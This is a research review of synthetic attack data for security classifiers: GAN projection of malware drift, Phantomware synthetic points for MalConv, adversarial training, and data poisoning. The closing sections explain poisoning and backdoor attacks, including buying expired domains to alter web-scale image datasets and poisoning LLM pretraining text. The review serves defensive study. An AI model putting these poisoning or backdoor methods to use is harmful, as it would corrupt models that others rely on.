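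Some changes in malware have nothing to do with evasion. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) describes an older classification of changes that includes bug fixes, new functions, and side effects of new compilers and libraries. *TIF* (2025), a study of Android malware, found that the features of one long-lived family shifted partly because Android's programming interfaces had changed. A search for inputs that fool a classifier cannot anticipate a new compiler, but a model of past change might if some families had already switched to it.

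### Two generators of future samples

Both generators work on lists of features from the EMBER project, not on programs. EMBER describes each Windows file by 2,381 numbers covering its bytes, text strings, headers and imported functions. Nobody checked whether the generated lists correspond to files that could run. Bošanský and colleagues defend this choice by citing earlier work in which attacks on well-chosen features also hardened classifiers against real attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues showed in their Windows experiment that such hardening can fail.

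The adversarial generator starts with a real malware sample and alters it by following the classifier's gradient, as PGD did in the hardening experiments, but it also corrects impossible values, such as negative counts. The study used PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every feature by the same amount. These changes depend on the current classifier, not on what criminals have done recently. Bošanský and colleagues acknowledge that training on such samples may harden a classifier against malware that never appears.

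The projecting generator is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. A generator $G$ alters malware from an earlier period, and a discriminator tries to tell the altered samples from real malware of a later period. There are no before-and-after pairs to learn from, because nobody knows which file in March "became" which file in April. The generator could therefore cheat by producing the same convincing output whatever it received. To prevent this, Bošanský and colleagues used a design called a CycleGAN, in which a second generator $G_b$ has to turn the later version back into the earlier one. Training penalises the amount

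$$\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_x\lVert x - G(G_b(x))\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_z\lVert z - G_b(G(z))\rVert_1\right),$$

where $z$ is an earlier sample, $x$ is a later one, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences across features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The networks also receive the name of the malware family, so they can learn a different change for each one. When generating new samples, the researchers combined every malware sample with every family name, so that a change learned from one family could alter samples from another. This represents malware authors imitating one another. Because the generator reproduces how attacks have changed rather than the attacks themselves, its samples can differ from everything in the archive while still being derived from it.

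### Splitting the data by time

If researchers split dated files at random into training and test sets, the classifier trains on files from the same weeks as the test files. Bošanský and colleagues split by date instead. On EMBER2018, a public collection of one million files, they trained on three months of files and tested on the next month, and did this nine times. They also trained on four weeks and tested on the following week, using 3.7 million files that Avast, the antivirus company where most of them worked, had received between July and December 2019.

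The researchers compared each method with a classifier retrained for every period on real files alone. This is a demanding baseline because classifiers decay fast, so almost any method would look good against an old one. On Avast's files, classifiers from July and early August caught only 60% to 75% of malware in October test weeks, while those trained on September's files caught more than 95%. The decay wasn't steady, and even the old classifiers recovered to above 80% for one week in late November.

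The other reference point is an upper bound, a classifier whose training data include real files from the test period (though not the test files themselves). No company could build it in time to use it. Its advantage over the retrained classifier shows how much there is to gain from good prediction. Some malware is hard to detect only because it looks like harmless software, and knowing the future doesn't help with that. For a method with detection rate $D$, the share of the possible gain it captures is

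$$\frac{D_{\text{method}} - D_{\text{retrained}}}{D_{\text{upper}} - D_{\text{retrained}}}.$$

The name "upper bound" is slightly too strong, since a different model or mix of training data could exceed it. In the main comparison, future files made up only a quarter of the malware in each training batch.

### How much each generator helped

Bošanský and colleagues first tried adversarial training on all the malware, with all 2,381 features. The hardened classifiers caught more of the generated adversarial samples, but the training barely helped them detect the next period's malware. PGD training did up to 3 points worse than ordinary retraining. FGSM training gained 1.2 points in two months of EMBER2018 when the threshold allowed few false positives, and lost about 0.6 points on average when the threshold allowed more.

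In that experiment even the upper bound gained little on Avast's files, because not much changes in a week. The researchers therefore limited the second experiment to the 21 families in each collection that had changed most. They also cut the number of features to 100, because GANs take a lot of computation to train. They set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of harmless files in held-out data. The table shows the average change in detection rate, in percentage points, compared with ordinary retraining.

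| Added to the training data | EMBER2018 | Avast 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples (FGSM) | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| Projected change (GAN) | +1.3 | +3.2 |
| Real malware from the test period (upper bound) | +5.9 | +7.0 |

Projection captured about 22% of the possible gain on EMBER2018 (1.3 of 5.9) and about 46% on Avast's files (3.2 of 7). It beat ordinary retraining in every test month of EMBER2018. It fell behind in two Avast weeks, by 0.5 and 2 points, both within the standard error. In the best week, beginning 30 September 2019, it gained 13 points. An antivirus company might care more about such a week than about the average.

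The share may be higher on Avast's files because the predictions were for the next week rather than the next month, and a trend is more likely to hold over the shorter period. But Avast's collection also had exact dates and an even supply of files, while EMBER2018 recorded only the month and had an uneven supply.

These gains apply to a favourable selection of malware. The researchers chose the 21 families by measuring how far each family's test data differed from its training data, which a company could not know in advance. This makes sense for testing whether prediction can work at all, but the average gain over all malware would probably be smaller. If the chosen families made up a fifth of all malware and projection did nothing for the rest, the average gain would fall from 3.2 points to 0.64. The cut to 100 features may also have increased the gain, because a classifier with all 2,381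 might already catch some of the malware that projection helped the smaller one to catch.

In the last Avast test week, the classifier trained on projected samples had three times the false positive rate of the ordinary one. If the ordinary classifier was near its 1% target, that means about 20,000 extra false alarms per million harmless files. The difference also makes that week's detection rates hard to compare. Bošanský and colleagues found no other large difference in false positive rate between the methods in the second experiment.

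It is also unclear why projection helped. The researchers did not examine the quality of the generated samples in detail, so the benefit could have come from added variety rather than correct prediction. The adversarial examples provide a partial check, since they took up the same share of each training batch and didn't help much. A better check would be to use a GAN trained to convert between two random halves of the same month, which would add variety but no information about change over time.

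### Why adversarial training did better against spam

Bošanský and colleagues had reason to expect more from adversarial training because of two studies of spam. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) treated spam filtering as a game in which the sender can alter messages but incurs a larger penalty for larger alterations. They trained filters to play the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Bošanský and colleagues report that the F1 score of ordinary filters fell by up to 17% over time, compared with up to 7% for the game-trained filters.

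Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012), in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, chose the filter's weights $w$ by solving

$$\min_w \max_a \left[-\alpha\lVert a\rVert^3 + \beta\lVert w\rVert^3 + \sum_i \text{loss}\left(y_i,\, w^{\mathsf T}(x_i + a)\right)\right].$$

Here $x_i$ is an email's features, $y_i$ is its label, and $a$ is the shift the attacker applies. The term with $\alpha$ limits the size of the shift, because spam still has to convey its message, and the term with $\beta$ keeps the filter simple. The filter, trained once on the 2,000 oldest emails, classified the next four years of email with almost no loss of accuracy. In a companion study by Colbaugh and Glass, according to Bošanský and colleagues, a standard filter fell from 97% to 75% accuracy over four years, while the game-trained filter stayed above 95%.

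The spam and malware results differ partly because the baselines differed. Nobody retrained the spam filters during these tests, whereas the malware study compared every method with a freshly retrained classifier. The game-trained filters had hardly any advantage on one of Brückner and colleagues' four email collections, which covers only about three months. Frequent retraining similarly leaves little time for malware to change between updates. Bošanský and colleagues measured long-term decay only for ordinary classifiers, so adversarial training might still slow the decay of a malware detector that nobody updates.

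The amount of training data differed as well. Brückner and colleagues trained their filters on 400 emails in the main test, and the advantage of game training shrank as they increased the number to 3,200. Four weeks of Avast's files supplied roughly 390,000 training examples. An ordinary classifier trained on that many may already have learned most of what it could learn from the adversarial examples.

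Colbaugh and colleagues followed spam for ten quarters and found that its average features moved almost steadily towards those of legitimate mail. An attack model that makes spam look more legitimate will therefore generate something like the following year's spam. Gradient attacks on a malware classifier also make malware look more harmless to the classifier, but they do so by changing whichever features the classifier is sensitive to, and malware authors apparently changed other things.

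Even for spam, the size of the change was hard to predict. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate from recent emails how much senders would alter their messages, but concluded that even the newest training emails differed too much from later ones for this to work. Preparing for change also lowers a filter's performance when senders change nothing. On one provider's unaltered email, an ordinary filter had an F1 score of 0.957, and one trained with a game model of the sender had 0.924. When the sender altered messages as the game predicts, the ordinary filter scored 0.912 and the game-trained one 0.925.

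### Newer collections of dated malware

The malware in Bošanský and colleagues' experiments is now seven or eight years old. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) released features and labels for 3.2 million files that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. VirusTotal is a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. The collection has exact dates and equal numbers of files for each of 64 weeks, which removes the two faults that Bošanský and colleagues found in EMBER2018. The first 52 weeks are for training and the last 12 for testing.

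A standard classifier caught 94.48% of the malware in those 12 weeks at a 1% false positive rate, without retraining. Joyce and colleagues conclude that it resists several weeks of drift. The classifier had a year of training data, compared with four weeks in the Avast experiment, and a longer history may leave less for a generator to add. But they didn't train an upper-bound classifier on files from the test weeks, so we can't tell how many files the standard classifier missed because malware had changed.

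They tested the classifier on 2,709 malicious files from 75 families absent from training, mixed with 303,000 harmless files. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a classifier finds most of the malware and most of its alarms are right. It was 0.90, compared with 0.997 for the full test set. Part of the drop occurred because malware made up half of the full test set but less than 1% of this one. At a 1% false positive rate, the harmless files would set off about 3,030 alarms, so even if the classifier caught every malicious file, only about 47% of its alarms would be right.

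EMBER2024 also has a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal detected at first. When VirusTotal scanned them again at least 30 days later, at least five unrelated products detected each one. The same classifier scored only 0.57 on these files. Malware made up about 2% of the files in this test, a larger share than in the test on new families, so the share of malware can't explain the lower score. The challenge files are the closest thing in the collection to a record of successful evasion, though some may have gone undetected for other reasons.

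However, *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) reports that only 605 of the 4,868 Windows files in the challenge set first appeared after the training period. The classifier had trouble with the rest even though its training data came from the same months, so projecting past change forward is not an obvious remedy. The set would be a good place to try adversarial examples again because its files, unlike later malware in general, all got past detectors.

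Raff and Kapoor also show how much a time split depends on good dates. Windows programs carry a compile date, but authors can set it to anything, and in EMBER2024's test set only 22% of the Windows files had one within 30 days of their first appearance on VirusTotal. None of the models they trained could usefully order files by age; the best rank correlation with the true order was 0.22, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is no relation. Researchers therefore need dates from an outside service, but those record when someone submitted a file, which may be well after its author made it. Earlier work they cite found that antivirus companies may see a file 100 days before VirusTotal does, so some "future" files in a weekly test could be older than the files in the training set.

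The failure to order files by age also suggests that Windows software, unlike spam, did not change steadily in one direction. If it had, a model should have been able to date files at least roughly. There could still be trends within single families, which are what the GAN was meant to learn. The models may also have been poor at extrapolating, since one of them usually assigned later files to dates within its training period.

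Projection within families is also harder if families come and go quickly. *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) used monthly collections of Windows malware from March to December 2024, each with 81 to 126 families. In a given month, 27% to 50% of the families had not appeared the month before. Some may have been old families returning, but a new family has no past change to project, so the generator can only borrow changes from other families.

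Retraining is expensive mainly because experts have to label new files, but newer methods need fewer expert labels than the methods available in 2019. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) cut labelling by up to 90%, with detection comparable to full retraining, by having experts label only the most informative files and letting the detector label those it classified with high confidence. Li and Bertino used no new labels and came within 4 points of the accuracy of a fully labelled update. Both methods need samples of the new malware before they can adapt, so a detector is still exposed when a change first appears. Projected samples could help during that period.

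## Generated data for malware families with few known samples

A generator that extrapolates from how a malware family has changed needs a history of that family, but a new campaign may have left only a handful of known files. *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) addresses this case by generating points in a detector's internal representation rather than programs, starting from harmless files and moving towards the few known malicious ones. After training on these points, the detector caught 558 of 570 later files, up from 510. Training on the output of 11 published evasion attacks did about as well. Both methods also raised the number of false alarms, and it is unclear how much of the gain would have come from simply making the detector flag files more readily.

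### How Phantomware makes a synthetic point

The detector is MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. Its earlier layers turn each file into a list of 128 numbers, and its last layer uses that list to label the file harmful or harmless. Phantomware generates new lists and gives them straight to the last layer, so there is no program to build, run or check. Nobody knows whether any real program would produce a given list.

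Rullo expects the hardest malware to be the kind that looks most like ordinary software, and examples of ordinary software are plentiful. Phantomware therefore starts from 2,000 harmless files. Half are the ones closest to the family's known malware, and the other half lie at the outer edges of the harmless data, where the detector has seen few examples. The formula for a synthetic point is

$$\tilde{m} = g + \alpha\Delta, \qquad \Delta_i = w_i\,(\mu_{M,i} - \mu_{G,i}).$$

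Here $g$ is the list for one harmless file, and $\Delta$ is the direction from harmless files towards the malware family. In dimension $i$, $\mu_{M,i}$ is the average of the family's known files and $\mu_{G,i}$ is the average of the chosen harmless files. The weight $w_i$, which never exceeds 1, is largest where the two groups differ a lot compared with the spread within each group. The number $\alpha$, drawn at random between 0.1 and 1 for each point, sets how far the point moves.

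This works even with one known malicious file, whose values then serve as the family average. But $\Delta$ is the same for every point in a family, so all the variety comes from the harmless files and from $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 0.1, a point moves at most a tenth of the way between the two averages in any dimension, and Rullo still labels it malware. A detector trained on such points will probably flag some harmless files.

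Rullo then retrains only the last layer, on 2,000 real files and 50 synthetic points, to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{syn}}.$$

The two terms are the average errors on real files and on synthetic points. Rullo set $\lambda$ to 2, so the synthetic term counts double.

### Detection of later files

The malware came from BODMAS, a public collection of Windows malware from August 2019 to September 2020. Rullo used the 57 families with at least 100 files each and treated each in turn as the new campaign. That family's ten newest files went into the test set. The five before them went into the training set, along with about 44,500 malicious files from the other families. Rullo left out the family's older files.

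MalConv detected all ten test files in each of 34 families. All 60 of its misses were in the other 23 families, which Rullo concentrated on. Phantomware improved detection in 20 of those 23. If MalConv still detected every file in the 34 families, detection in the 23 rose from 170 to 218 of 230 files, or from 74% to 95%.

Each family has only ten test files, so one file changes a family's score by ten points. Rullo chose the 23 families because MalConv had missed some of their test files, and measured the improvement on those same files. Some misses must have been partly bad luck in training, and almost any retraining might have fixed a few of them. Retraining the last layer on the 2,000 real files alone would have shown how many, but Rullo doesn't report that result.

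The setup is also easier than a real new campaign. The five training files come just before the test files, so they probably resemble the test files more than a family's first five files would. Rullo split the data by date only within each family, so training files from other families may be newer than the test files. Most of the 582 families in BODMAS have fewer than the 15 files the design requires, so the study could not use them.

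Other detectors do miss more malware from new families. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained a decision-tree model on the first three months of BODMAS and set its threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate. In later months, the model caught 97% to 99% of malware from known families and 70% to 96% from families absent from its training data. Monthly retraining on real files raised overall detection in the last two months from 96.2% to 99.5%, and the false positive rate was below 0.2% in all months but one. Synthetic points would therefore be most useful in the first weeks of a campaign, before enough real files have arrived for retraining.

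MalConv also leaves more room for improvement than some alternatives. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 Windows malware detectors trained on the same data. MalConv scored 0.99 out of 1 on files from the training period, but 0.52 on files from later years and 0.18 against evasion attacks. A decision-tree model using expert-designed features scored 0.99, 0.78 and 0.80 on the same three tests. Rullo says Phantomware can be applied to any machine-learning detector, but tested it only on MalConv.

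### The cost in false alarms

MalConv flagged fewer than 1% of harmless files before the extra training and between 1% and 8% afterwards, depending on the family. If one new file in 1,000 is malicious, a false positive rate of 8% would produce about 80,000 false alarms per million new files, compared with at most 1,000 correct ones.

The acceptable false positive rate depends on the product. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, write that malware detection often requires a rate of 0.01% or lower. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* treats 0.5% to 2% as typical. A rate of 8% is too high by either standard, unless flagged files only go on to a slower second check. It is still far lower than in two earlier attempts to train malware classifiers on attacks, which raised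 the rate to as much as 85% and 67%, according to *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019).

Any detector catches more malware if it flags more files. Rullo acknowledges this trade-off but doesn't report how many test files the original MalConv would have caught with its threshold lowered to match the retrained version's false positive rate. We therefore can't tell how much of the gain from 510 to 558 came from the synthetic points being in the right places. Ponte and colleagues avoided this problem for MalConv and the five other detectors with adjustable thresholds by setting each one to a 1% false positive rate before comparing them.

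Several of Rullo's other results resemble the effects of a lower threshold. The retrained detector also caught more malware from families it had not been retrained for. Rullo tried different choices of harmless starting files for one family, Vflooder, and the detector that caught the most malware also raised the most false alarms. Increasing $\lambda$ similarly reduced misses and increased false alarms over the whole test set.

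The best evidence that the points carry information about a particular family would come from swapping families. Rullo did this by replacing each family's direction $\Delta$ with one from another family picked at random. The family's own direction gave better detection in 14 of the 23 cases. Rullo concludes that family-specific information plays an important role, but this is weak evidence. If the own direction lost the other nine, a fair coin would do as well about one time in five. (Some of the nine may have been ties, which would make the evidence somewhat stronger.)

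### Comparison with 11 evasion attacks

Rullo argues, with a short proof, that the obvious alternative of running published evasion attacks on the five known files and training on the results is unreliable. A detector might correctly flag every working variant of a file, leaving no successful attack to find. Even if one exists, no fixed number of steps is certain to find it.

The proof is correct but matters less for defence than it seems to, because a detector that flags every working variant of a file doesn't need hardening against those variants. Variants that fail to evade the detector are also new examples of the family, so a defender could train on them, though Rullo kept only those that evaded it. Phantomware always produces a point because adding two lists of numbers always gives another list, but this doesn't make the point a plausible forecast of malware.

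The 11 attacks produced between 2 and 155 successful samples per family, and three of them produced none for more than 90% of families. Together, the attacks produced 4,336 samples from 285 real files, or about 15 per file. The paper reports a combined yield of 1.383 samples per file, but that is the average for a single attack. Every family yielded some samples, and only 1.7% of the real files yielded none.

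Rullo retrained MalConv's last layer on the attack samples for each of the 23 families, in the same way as for Phantomware. Detection was comparable except in five families, where Phantomware did better. The attack samples also raised the false alarm rate, to more than 10% in three families. Rullo describes Mira as having the fewest attack samples of the 23 families, with 46. The families with only a few samples were therefore probably among the 34 that MalConv already detected perfectly, and the comparison may be little evidence of what happens when attacks mostly fail.

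Phantomware's clearest advantage is speed. It took about six minutes per family, nearly all of it spent choosing harmless files, while the 11 attacks took 655 minutes (about 11 hours) in total. That total doesn't include time for checking that the altered malware still worked, which Rullo didn't do. Most of it probably did, because the attacks are designed to keep programs working.

### Diversity and quantity

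Rullo concludes that the diversity of generated data matters more than its quantity, partly because 500 synthetic points did no better than 50. That comparison was limited in two ways. With 50 points the detector already caught all but 12 of the 570 files, so there was little left to gain. And because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{syn}}$ is an average, using ten times as many points did not give the synthetic data ten times the influence. When Rullo did change that influence, by varying $\lambda$ on Vflooder, the results changed.

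The other evidence comes from training on one attack at a time. These are the results for Vflooder:

| Attack that produced the training samples | Samples | Test files caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original MalConv) | 0 | 1 |
| Header extension | 5 | 10 |
| Slack perturbation | 6 | 10 |
| GAMMA padding | 36 | 10 |
| Header perturbation | 2 | 4 |
| Padding and slack | 4 | 4 |
| GAMMA section shift | 49 | 4 |
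| Previous three combined | 55 | 4 |

Five samples from one attack did better than 49 from another, and pooling samples from the three less useful attacks didn't help. The number of samples clearly doesn't decide the result, but it is less clear that diversity does. Rullo judged diversity from a two-dimensional plot rather than measuring it. In the plot, samples from the three successful attacks lay farther from the family's known files than the other samples did. That distance indicates novelty rather than diversity, because five samples could all be far from the known files and still be close to each other.

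The scores in the table are also suspiciously uniform. After training, the detector caught either four files or ten. One possible reason is that the ten test files include groups of near-copies, which the detector catches or misses together. If so, the table contains fewer independent results than it appears to. In Rullo's other detailed example, Mira, the original MalConv caught nine of the ten files, so the most and least useful attacks differed by a single file.

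McFadden and colleagues left the same question open in their comparison of REPLICANT and APG. A cleaner test would vary only how much the samples differ from each other, while holding constant the number of samples and their average distance from the known files.

### Why infeasible data might have helped here

In the earlier Windows experiment by Dyrmishi and colleagues, training on infeasible malware records gave almost no protection. The two studies used different detectors, data and tests, so any explanation of why their results differ is a hypothesis.

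The tests may account for much of the difference. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested their model with AIMED, which keeps altering a program until it fools the model. Rullo's main test used later files from the same families, which were probably not written to fool MalConv in particular. If many of the missed files were just on the wrong side of MalConv's boundary, a small shift in the boundary would catch them, but an attacker who can keep searching would still find a way past it. Rullo's retrained detector also caught 1,886 of 1,961 evasion samples, but the attacks had made those samples to fool MalConv before it was retrained.

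The type of model may matter as well. Dyrmishi and colleagues used a random forest, which can learn to recognise a small region around the generated examples without changing its other decisions. Training on PGD's examples left its accuracy on ordinary files unchanged at 90.60%, which fits this account. Rullo retrained only MalConv's last layer. If that layer is linear, as last layers usually are, moving the boundary to include a few new points also moves it for other files. This would explain both the extra detections and the extra false alarms.

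Other research on detectors that read raw bytes shows that training on infeasible programs can help against working attacks. Lucas and colleagues found that training on randomly transformed programs that still worked didn't stop the attacks. Training on programs whose bytes were changed to mislead the detector, without regard for whether the programs still ran, gave some robustness against all three attacks they tested. In this comparison, exploiting the detector's weaknesses mattered more than keeping the programs feasible.

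That method badly reduced accuracy on ordinary files. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) improved the method by keeping the altered files closer to the original data and making the changes more like those of real evasion attacks. The improved method could cut the strongest attack's success rate from 100% to less than 20%, while the detector still caught over 95% of ordinary malware at a 0.1% false positive rate. Infeasible training data therefore does not have to cause as many false alarms as Phantomware's points did.

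Using a neural network is not enough, however. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* tested a network that reads programs as images. Training it on PGD's infeasible examples gave no consistent protection against MalGuise's altered programs, or vice versa.

The results from Lucas and colleagues fit the explanation Dyrmishi and colleagues gave for their own results, that infeasible examples help when they resemble the attacks the detector will face. The malware records produced by PGD did not resemble those produced by AIMED. Rullo's synthetic points are spread over the gap between harmless files and the malware family, where later variants may well appear. For Vflooder, a two-dimensional plot shows the synthetic points extending towards the test files. Measuring the distances between synthetic points and test files in all 128 dimensions, for all 23 families, would show whether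 families with closer points also gained more.

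## Data poisoning, where few real attacks are on record

Rullo had five known files to work from for each malware family, but researchers who study data poisoning usually have no recorded attack to work from. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 28 organisations feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. Yet in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) write that they know of no real attack that has poisoned a web-scale dataset, meaning one with millions or billions of items from the internet.

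Because few real poisoning attacks are on record, researchers judge a synthetic attack by its threat model rather than by its resemblance to observed attacks. They ask how much of the training data the attacker controls, how much the attacker knows about the model, and whether the attacker knows the exact inputs on which the model is meant to fail. In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model completely, and in a black-box attack only partly or not at all. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, found that some attacks work only if the attacker knows the test inputs, which earlier papers had not stated explicitly.

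In targeted poisoning, the attacker must know the few chosen inputs in advance but doesn't have to alter them. In backdoor poisoning, a pattern called the trigger, such as a phrase or a small patch in a picture, sets off the failure. Cinà and colleagues also describe indiscriminate poisoning, which makes a model worse in general.

### Success rates that depended on the test

Schwarzschild and colleagues examined four attacks on image classifiers. Feature Collision and Convex Polytope are targeted attacks, while Clean-Label Backdoor and Hidden Trigger Backdoor are backdoor attacks. The researchers re-created a main test from each original paper as faithfully as they could, and the attacks succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time.

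The original tests had little in common. The number of poisoned images ranged from 5 to 800. Three of the four tests used types of model that few people would deploy. In three, the model had already trained on a clean version of the image set that was later poisoned. The Convex Polytope paper tested only one pair of classes, ships and frogs, and the Hidden Trigger paper reported only ten trials on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs that all four tests used. The designers of all four attacks said that their poisoned images looked natural, but in the re-creation Feature Collision made a photograph of a cat unrecognisable.

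Schwarzschild and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. The table gives success rates in percent. A dash means that the original test already met the condition or that nobody ran the test.

| Change to the original test | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-Label Backdoor | Hidden Trigger Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Ordinary training methods | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
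| A widely used model (ResNet-18) | 4 | – | 80 | 18 |
| Smaller changes to the images | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Different images for earlier training | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| A type of model the attacker hasn't seen | 4 | 16 | – | 2 |
| Mirror image of the target | 7 | 40 | – | – |

"Ordinary training methods" here means the most common optimiser plus random flips and crops of the training images. Developers already use these methods for reasons unrelated to poisoning, and they nearly eliminated Clean-Label Backdoor. (For Convex Polytope, the paper's prose gives 19%, but its appendix gives 12%.) The last row shows what happens when the attacker doesn't know the exact input. An attacker who wants a camera to misread their own car can't know exactly which picture the camera will take, and mirroring the picture reduced Feature Collision from 92% to 7%.

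Making the test more realistic didn't always make an attack less successful, as Convex Polytope's 100% result shows. The changes also affected the attacks so differently that their ranking in one test is a poor guide to their ranking in another.

Papers typically measure an attacker's resources by the percentage of the training data the attacker controls, but this measure is unreliable without the size of the dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the percentage at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of the Convex Polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of the Clean-Label Backdoor attack rose from 6% to 92%.

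### The common benchmark

To compare attacks fairly, Schwarzschild and colleagues built a benchmark with the same images, models and limits for every attack. No pixel value could change by more than 8 steps out of 255. In the transfer-learning tests, a model that had learned from one collection of images then trained only its last layer on a different collection, which contained the poison. For CIFAR-10, that meant 25 poisoned images among 2,500. In the other tests the whole model trained from scratch, with 500 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000. They ran similar tests on TinyImageNet, which has more classes, and added two newer targeted attacks, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew. These are the success rates in percent:

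| Attack | CIFAR-10, known model | CIFAR-10, unknown model | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, known model | TinyImageNet, unknown model | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |
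| Clean-Label Backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

When the attacker didn't know the model, no attack in the transfer tests succeeded more than 10.5% of the time. Some of those successes would probably have happened without any poison. The CIFAR-10 models in these tests classified about 75% to 80% of ordinary images correctly. If their errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, a clean model would pick the attacker's class 2% or 3% of the time. The paper's appendix also gives lower figures for some of the same tests, such as 24% instead of 33% for Convex Polytope against a known model, but the differences don't change the overall conclusion.

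Witches' Brew was the clear exception in training from scratch on CIFAR-10, and its 26% success rate is an average over three types of model. The rate was 45% on the type that the attacker had access to, 25% on another and 8% on the third. For a company whose model is secret, the 8% and 25% are probably better guides to the danger than the 45%.

The benchmark's CIFAR-10 transfer tests favor the attacker in one respect, by giving them control of 25 of the 250 images in a class, or 10%. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten class names, the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, 10% of one class is 0.01% of the data, far below the shares in most of the poisoning literature.

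In other respects the benchmark may restrict the attacker too much. The limit on pixel changes matters only if somebody inspects the images, and Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker who poisons an uncurated dataset doesn't need to fool human annotators. Gilmer and colleagues raised the same problem with tests built from invisible changes. The benchmark's attacker also prepares against only one model. With 250 poisoned images, Feature Collision succeeded against unknown models 17% of the time when prepared this way, but 69% of the time when prepared against several models. The low black-box success rates are therefore partly a result of the attacker's limited preparation.

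### Assumptions that favour the attacker

Cinà and colleagues argue more broadly that the literature often tests attacks under unrealistic conditions. Some indiscriminate attacks on neural networks assume control of nearly the whole training set, so their success is unsurprising. Many studies of targeted attacks use the same test images to prepare the attack and to measure its success, which doesn't show that the attack would still work if the lighting or camera angle changed. Most backdoor studies insert the trigger digitally, so it reaches the model almost unaltered.

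Cinà and colleagues recommend giving the attacker less knowledge and control over only a small share of the data, and testing on real applications. But they also ask for attacks that adapt to the defender, which usually requires more knowledge. The limited attacks suit forecasts of average-case failure, while the adaptive attacks suit worst-case tests, which Cinà and colleagues accept are valuable.

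Their survey also suggests that when researchers have no observed attacks to imitate, they imitate each other's. They counted around fifty defences tested against backdoors triggered by a patch, but only eleven tested against triggers that are natural features of a picture, such as sunglasses. Early papers used patches, and nothing in the record of real attacks justifies the continued emphasis on them.

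*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) extends the complaint to large language models. Most threat models assume that the attacker can insert or alter training data, but developers clean their data thoroughly before using it. The paper calls for more evidence that outsiders can get poisoned data through this cleaning.

### Whether an outsider can reach the data

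Carlini and colleagues had already sought to provide some of that evidence for web-scale datasets. Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so each user downloads the images separately. When a web domain expires, whoever buys it can change what later users download. The researchers estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in any of the datasets they priced. For LAION-400M, which has about 400 million images, that is roughly 40,000 images.

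The researchers bought some of the expired domains, served no images, and counted visitors. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have affected. They then replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials. In a separate test, the attack made a safety filter wrongly flag a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

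That share is 4,000 times smaller than the 1% in the CIFAR-10 benchmark, though the models and attacks differ too much for a direct comparison. The attacker in these trials still had to know the exact image in advance, an assumption that Cinà and colleagues criticised. The assumption is sometimes reasonable here, because someone who wants a filter to block a particular published photograph already has it.

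The estimate for Wikipedia is less certain. Carlini and colleagues calculated that well-timed edits could have put false content into 6.5% of the English articles in an official copy of the site, even if volunteers soon reversed the edits. They did not test this by editing Wikipedia, and they expected bans and edit limits to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

The study changed the threat model by showing how an outsider could get poisoned data into a large training set, though it did not make the poison itself more potent. A sceptic can still argue that nobody would bother, or that developers have closed the gap, as some have. The maintainers of six datasets published hashes, which are short codes that reveal whether a file has changed, and the main download tool gained an option to check them. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the study still came without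 hashes.

### From a percentage to a number

Language models learn from a huge body of text in a stage called pretraining, and developers train larger models on more text. Earlier work on poisoning this text assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, poisoning gets harder as models grow, because the attacker must supply more text. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

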